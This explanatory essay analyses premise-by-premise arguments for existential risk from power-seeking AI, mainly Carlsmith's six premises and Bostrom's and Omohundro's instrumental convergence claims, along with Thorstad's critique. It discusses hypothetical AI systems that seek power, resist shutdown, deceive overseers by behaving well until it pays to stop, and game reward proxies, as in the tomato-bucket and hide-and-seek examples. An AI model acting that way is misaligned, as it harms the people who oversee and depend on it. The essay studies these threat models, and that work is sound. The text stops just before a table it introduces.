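# How much instrumental convergence do premise-by-premise arguments for AI risk need?

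## The argument and the terms it uses

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced AI systems could one day permanently take control of the future away from humanity. One well-known argument for this view starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as power, resources and survival, serve a very wide range of final goals, so agents with different goals will tend to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it values because it helps with something else. According to the argument, AI systems that pursue goals will therefore tend to seek money, computing power, influence and continued existence, even where nobody wants them to.

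Even a weak tendency to seek power might support the case for catastrophic risk, depending on how many AI systems there are, how much each could do, and whether people would notice in time. Suppose that companies have put many thousands of highly capable systems to work, and that only three in every thousand would ever try to take power that nobody gave them. Some readers would call that rate negligible, while others would reply that a single success might be enough.

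### Why write the argument in steps

Opinions about the conclusion differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a small, vocal group that expects human extinction by default, theorists who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth serious study, and others who doubt the risk is that large. People with such different views can argue about the conclusion for years without identifying the source of their disagreement.

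A premise-by-premise argument breaks its conclusion into a chain of claims and gives each one a probability. The main example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on such risks. Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on his numbers, but he prefers them to a phrase like "significant risk" because they allow more "productive disagreement". Two people may have different reasons for thinking the danger is small. One may doubt that anybody will build the relevant AI systems in the coming decades, while the other expects them soon but thinks they will be easy to control, so different evidence would change their minds.

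The probabilities combine by a rule for conditional probability, which is the probability of a claim on the assumption that the earlier claims in the chain are true. For three claims A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The upright bar means "given". For example, a woman travelling to a wedding by train will miss the ceremony if her first train runs late, the delay makes her miss her connection, and the next train arrives after the ceremony has begun. Suppose the first train runs late three times in ten. When it does, she misses the connection half the time. When both happen, the next train arrives too late four times in ten. The chance that all three happen is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%.

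The middle number must be the probability of missing the connection given that the train is late. Across all journeys, including punctual ones, passengers might miss that connection only one time in six. Using one sixth instead would give 0.02, a third of the correct probability, because multiplying by 0.3 already accounts for the punctual trains.

Two other features of the rule matter for AI. First, halving any factor halves the product, so one very small factor makes the whole product very small. If one factor in an argument for AI risk were the probability that a given system seeks power, and that probability were three in a thousand, the product could be no higher than three in a thousand. But a premise may instead concern the probability that at least one of many systems seeks power, which can be much larger. Second, the product covers only one route to the outcome. The traveller could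 also miss the wedding by falling ill. An outcome has a conjunctive structure if it needs every one of several things to happen, as in the late-train story, and a disjunctive structure if any one of several things would bring it about, as with missing the wedding for any reason.

### Where the power-seeking claim comes from

An early and influential statement came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He asked the audience to imagine a robot that plays chess. If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any course of action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own standard. A capable enough robot will therefore act to prevent it, even if nobody built in a fear of death. By the same reasoning, he argued that such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals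 from alteration, and acquire space, time, free energy and matter. He expected this of almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, whatever its design.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) reduces the argument about self-protection to one conditional. The logic is simple, partly because the robot in the example values only chess. A robot that also gave heavy weight to its owner's instructions could have good reason to let the owner switch it off. As Carlsmith notes, an agent's objectives can determine which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable.

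The philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence, and his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the standard definition. According to the thesis, attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals, which can be illustrated with his example of a machine whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The first is self-preservation, because a machine that is still running next year can calculate more digits. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals as they are, because a machine reprogrammed to count grains of sand would calculate few digits of pi. The third is cognitive enhancement, which would help it find better methods. The fourth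 is technological perfection, which would give it faster hardware and more efficient algorithms. The fifth is resource acquisition, because matter and energy can be turned into more computers. Bostrom warns that even an agent with such a harmless goal would often have reason to gather resources without limit and, if it could, to remove threats to itself. If it ever expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating.

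Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He pointed out that most adults file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Bostrom's thesis is more hedged than the pi example suggests. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that lacks efficient technology for gathering resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may find that expansion is not worthwhile. Bales and colleagues explain that careful writers refer to a wide variety of goals rather than all goals because more resources do not help an agent whose goal is to do nothing. They also report a serious objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Safety depends on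 the goals that future systems will actually have, and these may not be typical of goals in general because human intentions and training will shape them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that the concept of power plays little explicit part in Omohundro's or Bostrom's founding papers, and that later researchers took it up as a convergent goal in its own right. Power is a useful general term for survival, resources and knowledge, because an agent that has these can do more than one that doesn't.

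Tarsney also explains how the claim supports a conclusion about risk. Suppose agents with most possible goals tend by default to seek power. High intelligence does not guarantee goals that would cancel this tendency, and developers may struggle to be sure that training has removed it before they release a system. If the system is also far more capable than people, its pursuit of power could be disastrous for them. Each step is open to challenge, and Tarsney is unsure how much weight the argument as a whole deserves.

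The word "implying" is important in Bostrom's definition because it marks the step from a fact about what would help an agent to a prediction about what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than its defenders have established. The weakest claim is that power would help with most goals. A stronger one is that many agents will pursue power, and the strongest is that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

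### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A strategically aware system has a model good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans, but it is not an APS system because its model covers only the game.

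The six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the ones before it are true.

1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
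4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do a great deal of damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Several terms in the list need defining before anyone can assign it a probability. Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as anything that would be useful to many different agents with many different aims in the same surroundings. As he remarks, this makes the claim that power helps with most objectives true almost by definition. The prediction that AI systems will act on it could still be false.

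Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives rather than its mistakes. In Carlsmith's example, designers want an AI system to make money on the stock market. If it buys a share that then falls, it has done something unintended, but it was still trying to make money, so its behaviour was not misaligned. He compares a mistake like this to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company. He admits that he has no rigorous way to classify every case.

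Power-seeking is a narrower term still, and in this argument it means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power that its designers did not intend it to have. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may do serious harm, but engineers can step in and correct it. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to get more processing power, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith thinks this kind of behaviour is the most likely route to existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, because a system that seeks power works against the people trying to repair the damage.

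In the fifth premise, disempowerment means that practically all humans permanently lose power without having chosen to hand it over. One dominant AI system could cause this, or many competing ones could. Carlsmith compares the position of chimpanzees, which have lost out to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. Disempowerment doesn't require a war either, since a system could gain much of its power by selling useful goods and services. The threshold in the fourth premise is much lower, at a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, a terrible loss that would still leave people in charge of the recovery.

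Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. More loosely, it is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. The sixth premise is separate from the fifth because someone might accept that AI systems will take over and still expect them to create a good future. Carlsmith thinks they are unlikely to do so, though he does not argue the point at length. Bales and colleagues use the wider term "catastrophic risk" for globally devastating harm as well as for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential, so a disaster from which humanity recovers could be catastrophic without being existential.

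A reader can judge an argument of this kind in five steps. The first is to state the power-seeking claim exactly, including how many systems it covers and how far they would go. The second is to find which premises depend on instrumental convergence, since Carlsmith does not mention it in any of the six. The third is to estimate the claim's probability from theory and from what AI systems have done so far, and the fourth is to combine the premises by the multiplication rule. The last is to substitute a weaker claim, such as one covering three systems in a thousand, and recalculate.

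## Separating how common power-seeking must be from how far it must go

Someone who predicts that AI systems will seek power might mean that nearly all of them will use a little more computing time than their owners allowed, or that one of them will try to take over the world. These predictions need different evidence and support different conclusions.

### Three claims under one name

Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the last. Goal Realization (the usefulness reading) is the claim that things such as power would help with a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit (the pursuit reading) is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (the catastrophic-pursuit reading) is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

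Thorstad uses himself as an example of why the usefulness reading doesn't establish the pursuit reading. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises on these values, but he would not abandon them even for a great deal of money. The pursuit reading concerns agents rather than individual goals, and agents usually have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one.

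The pursuit reading leaves open how much power an agent would seek. Most people sometimes pursue money in the sense that Thorstad does when he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer would rob a bank, and "precious few" seek total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks so few seek it partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

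Large amounts of power may be useful for fewer goals than small amounts are. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, expect that most people would accept an easy $10 million, but that many would avoid becoming president of the United States. The presidency would get in the way of somebody who wanted to play professional baseball or stay out of the news.

Levinstein and Rushing also separate two kinds of power an agent might want. Resource control is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. Goal-robust power means being in a good position to reach one's own goal whatever happens. If two people take a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, she has more goal-robust power without having taken anything from anyone. Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI system with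 goals will seek goal-robust power, but they are unsure whether this will lead it to seize resources. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Thorstad holds that only the last two premises, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, depend on the strongest reading. If AI systems sought power only in the way that employees seek salaries, we could not infer either premise from their behaviour. He concludes that defenders of the argument must show that AI systems would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their other goals.

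### How badly an agent's values would have to go wrong

The usual informal defence of the catastrophic-pursuit reading is that people will deploy many misaligned systems, which will pursue power until humanity has none. Thorstad objects that "misaligned" is too broad. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow governments to increase tea sales. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough.

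In catastrophic underweighting, an agent assigns far too little negative value to human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the negative value of disempowerment. Suppose an AI system scores one point for every theorem it proves and loses a fixed number of points if humanity loses power. For simplicity, assume that any attempt to seize the world's computers would succeed, and that the system's designers think the penalty should be a million points.

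The system can prove 1,000 theorems on its own computers and 3,000 with the world's computers. In a case of catastrophic underweighting, a mistake in training might leave it with a takeover penalty of only 500. A takeover would then score 3,000 − 500 = 2,500, which beats the 1,000 it would score without one. With the intended penalty of 1,000,000, a takeover would score −997,000, so the system would not attempt one.

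Now suppose the penalty is the full million, but the world's computers would let the system prove five million theorems. A takeover then scores four million, so the goal outweighs the penalty. The intended penalty is already in place, so restoring it cannot help. The designers would need a penalty larger than any number of theorems the system could prove, or a scoring rule that gave less and less credit for each extra theorem.

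Researchers give several reasons to expect misaligned goals, including that designers often reward a measurable substitute for what they want, and that a goal that produces good behaviour in training may produce bad behaviour elsewhere. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that flaws like these may arise and escape notice, but points out that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs.

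Thorstad also doubts that capable systems would misunderstand instructions so crudely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, it refused, explaining that it would be wrong to create unnecessary harm.

Thorstad's evidence counts against the idea that a capable system would take "cure cancer quickly" as permission to do anything. It is weaker evidence about what such a system would value. Carlsmith expects sophisticated systems to know what behaviour people are looking for even if their own objectives give them no reason to care about it, and a system with the goal of being released would have good reason to give reassuring answers. The tomato and chest experiments are also weak evidence that misalignment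 will stay mild, because those agents operated in tiny game worlds with nobody to disempower.

### A few systems or a wide range of them

Thorstad's strongest reading of instrumental convergence combines a claim about prevalence, or how many agents would seek power, with a claim about degree, or how far those agents would go. It requires that a wide range of agents be likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity.

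Carlsmith's wording allows power-seeking to be less common. High-Impact Failures concerns only "some deployed APS systems", and Disempowerment only "some of this power-seeking". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which uses related but not identical claims, also refers only to some capable, misaligned systems. Neither wording requires most, or even many, systems to seek power.

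Prevalence and degree can vary separately, as the table shows.

| | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|
| **High prevalence** | Most systems take extra computing time and give it back when an engineer objects. | Most systems would take permanent control of the world if they could. This is Thorstad's strongest reading. |
| **Low prevalence** | Three systems in a thousand take extra computing time and give it back when an engineer objects. | Three systems in a thousand would take permanent control of the world if they could. |

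The bottom right of the table can support the argument even though it falls far short of Thorstad's demand. Most people would never rob a bank, but banks still pay for vaults and guards because a few people would. Similarly, perhaps very few people want to rule the world, but a premise about some systems needs only a few that would seek that kind of power. Human societies have usually restrained such people because, as Carlsmith observes, most people are about as capable as their peers and face laws and social pressure. A system far more capable than everyone around it might escape these restraints.

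Low prevalence still makes the argument harder to defend. If one system is far ahead of all others, and only three systems in a thousand have the dangerous tendency, the leading system almost certainly lacks it. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent being power-seeking would be "more than enough to worry about", but that probability is far greater than three in a thousand. People could also use the other 997 systems to detect and resist the three. Carlsmith expects well-behaved AI systems to strengthen humanity's defences in this way.

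There is a better reason for Thorstad to insist that instrumental convergence hold for a wide range of agents. The claim is supposed to help people predict what a system will do when they know little about its goals. Some conceivable agent would obviously want to rule the world, but that isn't evidence that a company will build one. Defenders who give up the claim about a wide range therefore need another reason to expect such an agent among deployed systems. Carlsmith offers one when he argues that, as more organisations become able to build APS systems, some will probably be overconfident or careless about safety. This reason depends on how companies and governments behave, so evidence about their behaviour could strengthen or weaken it.

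A low degree of power-seeking, at the left of the table, is a more serious problem. The damage threshold in High-Impact Failures applies to all the systems together, so many systems that each seek only a little power might cross it. Disempowerment requires much more. Carlsmith accepts that some misaligned power-seeking poses little threat, and gives the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. A million such robots would cause great misery, but if they all stopped when told to, humanity would still control them.

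A measure of how far power-seeking goes also has to count the power people lose, because an agent can gain power without taking it from anybody. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without depriving the others of it. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and refuse to defer to each other. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show both that AI systems would seek a great deal of power and that they would do so at humanity's expense.

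### Whether many small seizures could add up

Defenders of the argument can reply that no single system has to go very far, because disempowerment concerns the total effect of power-seeking. Carlsmith argues that many systems acting without coordination could together cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. He compares deploying a risky system to emitting greenhouse gases, because each decision may add little to the danger while the total becomes very large.

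Thorstad's definition leaves open whether each agent must seek enough power to disempower humanity by itself, or whether it is enough for the agents to do so together. If the combined effect counts, many small seizures of power could satisfy the catastrophic-pursuit reading, but only if they were permanent, which depends on what each system does when people object.

The degree to which an agent seeks power has two parts, how much it takes and how firmly it keeps what it has taken. Suppose forty houses surround a village green, and each householder moves the garden fence outwards by a yard every year. The green will eventually disappear, although no householder set out to take it. But if they all move their fences back whenever the parish council complains, the green will survive however many of them try. Similarly, a very large number of AI systems can together take a lot of power even if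 each takes little, but it is much harder to see how they could do so if each gives everything back on request.

Even systems that hold on firmly to power may not disempower humanity. Carlsmith expects that visible failures would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Rival AI systems might also obstruct each other. If people could not take back power that a system had seized, perhaps because it had made more copies of itself than anyone could destroy, they might share power with it. This would fall short of the fifth premise, though Carlsmith thinks the situation would probably be dire by then. He also doubts that such an arrangement would be stable if the systems had long-term goals that more power would serve.

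Small seizures of power could also change how other systems behave. Carlsmith describes a system that behaves well for a long time after deployment because open power-seeking would be detected and corrected. If other systems disrupted society badly enough, it might decide that seeking power openly had become worth the risk. Its earlier good behaviour would have misled people about how far it was willing to go.

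The reply is therefore strongest when many systems take power, resist giving it back, and escape correction for long enough. These are substantial claims about AI systems and their supervisors, and the usefulness of power does not establish any of them.

### How to spot a change of reading

An argument goes wrong when its author defends a weaker reading and then relies on a stronger one. The wording often reveals the shift. "Useful", "helpful" and "has a reason to" belong to the usefulness reading, while "will seek" and "is likely to pursue" belong to the pursuit reading. "Disempowerment", "takeover" and "extinction" concern how far power-seeking goes. If the verb changes between the definition and the conclusion, the argument needs to justify the change.

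Bales and colleagues, for example, define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals. In their summary of the argument from power-seeking, advanced systems are "likely to engage in dangerous power-seeking" under certain assumptions. Because the definition covers only usefulness, those assumptions have to show that systems would pursue these subgoals and that the pursuit would be dangerous. They may do so, but they deserve more scrutiny than the definition does.

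Some statements about power-seeking sound extreme but claim only that power would be useful. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper critical of arguments for AI risk, quotes one from Bostrom, who warns that a pi machine would have a reason to acquire "unlimited" resources. Unlimited resources are a very high degree of power, but the machine could have a reason to acquire them and still not try. Thorstad, for example, has a reason to rob a bank, but his other values outweigh it.

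The same change can be hard to spot in examples. Carlsmith points out that few people would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is good evidence that people will take power when doing so is easy, but poor evidence that they would harm others to get it, since picking up the cheque hurts nobody. In discussing planning and strategic awareness, Carlsmith warns against using a weak version of a concept at one point and a stronger one at another, and the same caution applies to power. Thorstad makes a related objection, which he calls premise shifting, to a well-known mathematical argument. He thinks it supports a claim about avoiding shutdown instead of the claim about disempowerment.

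Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. A sceptic might argue that AI systems will not take over because most people have no wish to rule the world. This is evidence about how common the ambition is. It is a good reply to the claim that a wide range of agents would seek world power, but Carlsmith's premises concern only some of the systems that people deploy. To answer them, the sceptic would have to argue that systems with this ambition will be too rare for anyone to deploy one, or that people could stop the few that have it.

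## Where the power-seeking claim enters Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith labels one claim in his report Instrumental Convergence but doesn't assign it a probability. It affects his final estimate only through the premises that do have probabilities. To see how much the estimate depends on it, a reader has to consider how each premise's probability would change if AI systems turned out to have little interest in power.

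The probabilities are credences, or personal degrees of belief. He assigns 65% to Timelines, 80% to Incentives, 40% to Alignment Difficulty, 65% to High-Impact Failures, 40% to Disempowerment and 95% to Catastrophe. He multiplies them together:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

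### What Carlsmith means by Instrumental Convergence

The claim applies only to APS systems whose objectives are already problematic. Carlsmith writes that if some of a system's misaligned behaviour comes from planning towards such an objective, and the system understands what power could do for it, people should assume, "in general and by default", that it falls short of full PS-alignment, where PS stands for power-seeking.

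A system is fully PS-aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in misaligned ways. An input is information that reaches the system through a channel its designers intended, such as a text prompt. Tampering with the system's internal workings does not count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. The range of possible inputs is still enormous, which Carlsmith illustrates by imagining a nuclear bomb, an asteroid ten kilometres across and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. A system that would seek power in misaligned ways only in circumstances this strange would not be fully PS-aligned.

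The same standard would be very strict if applied to people. An accountant who would steal from her firm only to ransom a kidnapped child is not fully honest, but she could work there for forty years and never steal anything.

Instrumental Convergence therefore covers many systems but predicts little about each one. It does not specify how often a system would encounter an input that led it to seek power, or how much power it would then seek. When Carlsmith turns to the practical problem of preventing such behaviour, he asks readers to grant only that these systems have "at least some tendency" towards it.

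He also defines a weaker standard, under which a system is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will in fact receive. The accountant meets the equivalent standard of honesty as long as nobody kidnaps her child. Carlsmith says that people ultimately care about practical alignment. Full alignment is more reliable because it does not depend on predicting or controlling what a system will encounter.

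### Why he expects it to hold

Carlsmith's main reason for the power-seeking claim is that power is useful, so a planning system has an incentive to gain it. Strategic awareness lets the system recognise that incentive. He suggests thinking of power as a number of options. For example, someone with twenty keys is more likely to have one that opens a given door than someone with two. He thinks "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

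Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barriers. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders responded by taking the ramp first and locking it in their room. Neither team earned rewards directly for controlling these objects. Carlsmith sees this as a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful, but he admits it is unclear how much planning the agents did. Their trainers also didn't try to discourage them from taking resources, so we can infer little from the experiment about what would happen if they had.

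Some critics object that humans seek power because evolution favoured it, and that AI systems will have a different history. Carlsmith replies that his argument rests on the usefulness of power and does not assume that AI systems will resemble people. He takes more seriously a related objection that no one was trying to stop humans from evolving to seek power, whereas AI developers will try to build systems that don't seek it, and may find this easy.

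This is one reason he calls Instrumental Convergence an empirical claim, one that evidence could show to be false. He returns to the AI system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly favours one of two towns, and now supposes that it has all the abilities of an APS system. It plans skilfully to send electricity only to the favoured town, but it never considers a plan that involves gaining power. Such a system involves no contradiction, and training might produce one, because developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe. The other town would still suffer, but Carlsmith thinks it would be great news for existential safety if such systems were easy to build.

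He doubts that they will be, because the system would have to ignore a class of plans that it understands and that would serve its objective. He calls this "a delicate dance". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on the report, suggested that people do something similar, since they rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want. Carlsmith answers that murder usually would not get them what they want, because they think it wrong and have many other reasons to avoid it. He expects that people who would consistently gain from murder, such as sociopaths in lawless places, consider it much more often. This is plausible but does not settle the matter, because many people would profit from the death of a rich relative and never think of causing it.

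Another possible system would consider plans for seeking power but rate them all very badly. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of building such a system is closely related to the difficulty of giving AI systems good objectives in general. If a few firm prohibitions are easier to teach than a full set of good objectives, Instrumental Convergence is less likely to hold than he supposes.

Carlsmith names this part of the argument as one of his "top candidates" for places where his abstractions might mislead. It relies on his claim that we should expect a system to seek power in any situation where it would be planning towards a problematic objective, power would help, and the system could recognise this. He has tried to make this prediction reliable by building it into his definitions of planning and strategic awareness.

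If "planning" is defined strictly enough to justify the prediction, fewer future systems will qualify, and a reader should lower the probabilities of Timelines and Incentives. A looser definition will include more systems but make the prediction less reliable. Anyone who uses the loose definition for the first two premises and the strict one afterwards will get too high a total.

Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that avoids the concept of planning. Suppose a system has reliably produced a certain result in many complex situations, and we expect it to do so in a new situation where power would help. We should then expect the system to seek power there. He concedes that this argument is weaker if the trainers selected systems that produced the result without observable power-seeking, as careful trainers would try to do.

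### Timelines and Incentives

Neither of the first two premises requires any AI system to seek power. Carlsmith assigns 65% to Timelines, the premise that APS systems become "possible and financially feasible to build". He bases this number on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers.

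The power-seeking claim influences which systems the Timelines premise covers. Carlsmith singles out planning and strategic awareness because a system needs them before the usefulness of power can affect what it does. A reader can expect companies to have superb translation software soon without accepting Timelines, because such software might not plan at all.

Carlsmith gives 80% to the Incentives premise, that there will be "strong incentives to build APS systems". He uses the word "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table to catch fire. Similarly, companies might build planning systems because planning is useful, or just because the cheapest training methods happen to produce it.

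The 20% chance that this premise is false comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness will be less useful than they seem. Companies might rely on collections of specialised programs instead, though some of these collections would still fall under the argument. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with one program that predicts earnings, another that generates plans and a third that predicts whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical. None of these programs is trying to raise earnings, but together they form a system that plans to do so.

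Strong and early evidence of power-seeking could make Incentives less likely and later premises more likely. Carlsmith notes that developers may prefer other systems if planning systems create risks of this kind, though he also expects some developers to be less cautious than others.

### Alignment Difficulty

Alignment Difficulty, to which Carlsmith assigns 40%, is the first premise that depends on AI systems seeking power. The premise is that practically PS-aligned APS systems will be much harder to develop than APS systems that are not practically PS-aligned, "but which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".

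Flawed objectives alone would not make this premise true. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system trained to escape mazes. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. That objective is problematic, but a system that wandered harmlessly towards green arrows would still be PS-aligned. To support the premise, Carlsmith also needs a reason to think that systems with such objectives would seek power to achieve them, and Instrumental Convergence provides it.

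The two claims still differ in scope, since Instrumental Convergence concerns every physically possible input, while Alignment Difficulty concerns only "the inputs they'd encounter if deployed". Even if the accountant would steal to pay a ransom, the firm needs to worry only if somebody is likely to kidnap her child.

Developers have several ways to keep a system away from inputs that would lead it to seek power. They could give it only short-term objectives, which leave little time to gain and use power. They could build a system that is very good at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking and persuasion. They could also control its circumstances, as people do with each other. Carlsmith describes hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Carlsmith doesn't have to make Bob care about the company, because he pays Bob for his work and keeps him away from the company's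 bank account, and the law discourages theft.

Each of these methods has a weakness. Customers will want systems that can pursue long-term projects, and competition will push developers to build more capable ones. If Bob were a much better hacker, he might get into the bank account anyway, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less.

Carlsmith's figure is only 40%, even though he expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, partly because he thinks training strongly against observable power-seeking might go a long way. A system would need a particular set of motives to deceive its developers into releasing it, and ordinary testing should catch many other problems. He also notes that nobody will want a cleaning robot that kills the family cat. The dangerous systems are the ones that seem to work well, and developers may release them because they overestimate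 their control or fear falling behind a competitor.

### High-Impact Failures and the trillion-dollar threshold

High-Impact Failures, at 65%, also requires that companies or governments deploy such systems and that the systems then seek power in "misaligned and high-impact ways". Carlsmith sets the threshold for high impact at $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, and compares it with figures of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

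The damage must also come from power-seeking. If a faulty objective led the grid system to black out half a continent, and engineers could then simply reprogram it, the blackout would not count, however much damage it caused.

This threshold requires more than Instrumental Convergence does, since a system that seeks power on one bizarre input may never cause any damage. Carlsmith's reasons for 65% concern people as much as AI systems. He expects the least responsible developers to use risky systems first and others to follow for fear of being left behind, and he is pessimistic about international cooperation, citing the record on climate change. Against this, he expects people to see smaller incidents before the large ones, and he notes that almost everyone involved has reason to avoid damage on this scale. Some systems may also lack the abilities or long-term objectives needed to do so much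 harm.

If careless deployment is widespread enough, a fairly modest tendency to seek power might suffice for this premise. The systems would have to seek power in situations that arise in ordinary use, but none would need to aim to rule anyone.

### Disempowerment and Catastrophe

Disempowerment requires the power-seeking to "scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering" practically everyone, and Carlsmith gives this 40%. He thinks a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems would be in serious trouble, and he is far from certain that it would recover, though he does not consider disempowerment inevitable at that point.

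An AI system would need a way to gain power on this scale, such as stealing money, hacking into computers, hiring or deceiving people, or taking over automated factories and weapons. It would have to use these methods against defences stronger than today's, some run by other AI systems. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial".

The system would also have to be willing to use such methods. Carlsmith accepts that a system may seek power in some ways and not in others. For example, training might make a system unwilling to harm people directly but still willing to obtain computing time without permission. Instrumental Convergence would be true of that system, and so would Alignment Difficulty if it were a typical product of the best available methods. People might still control a world full of such systems. Disempowerment therefore needs further claims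 about how far AI systems would go and how well people could resist them.

The last premise, Catastrophe, assumes that humans have already lost power, so Carlsmith's 95% depends on what the AI systems would do with theirs. He is sceptical of the hope that all sufficiently intelligent beings would come to value the same good things. He points out that if a programmer builds a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not persuade it that winning is objectively right.

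Thorstad, by contrast, counts Catastrophe among the premises that need the strongest form of the power-seeking claim. The disagreement may arise because *What power seeking theorems do not show* treats the premises as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith makes each one conditional on those before it. As an unconditional claim, Catastrophe is true only if AI systems do disempower humanity, so it depends on everything that Disempowerment depends on. Carlsmith's version takes disempowerment as given, because the reader has already accounted for doubts about it in assessing the earlier premises.

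### Why one assumption moves three premises

The Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment premises all become more likely if AI systems have a strong tendency to seek power, so a reader who changes her mind about this tendency should revise her probabilities for all three.

Suppose she thinks a strong tendency and a weak one are equally likely. If it is strong, systems with flawed objectives will seek power in everyday situations and resist correction. If it is weak, they will seek power rarely and give up easily. The table gives her probability for each premise in each case, assuming the earlier premises are true. The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith offers no such breakdown.

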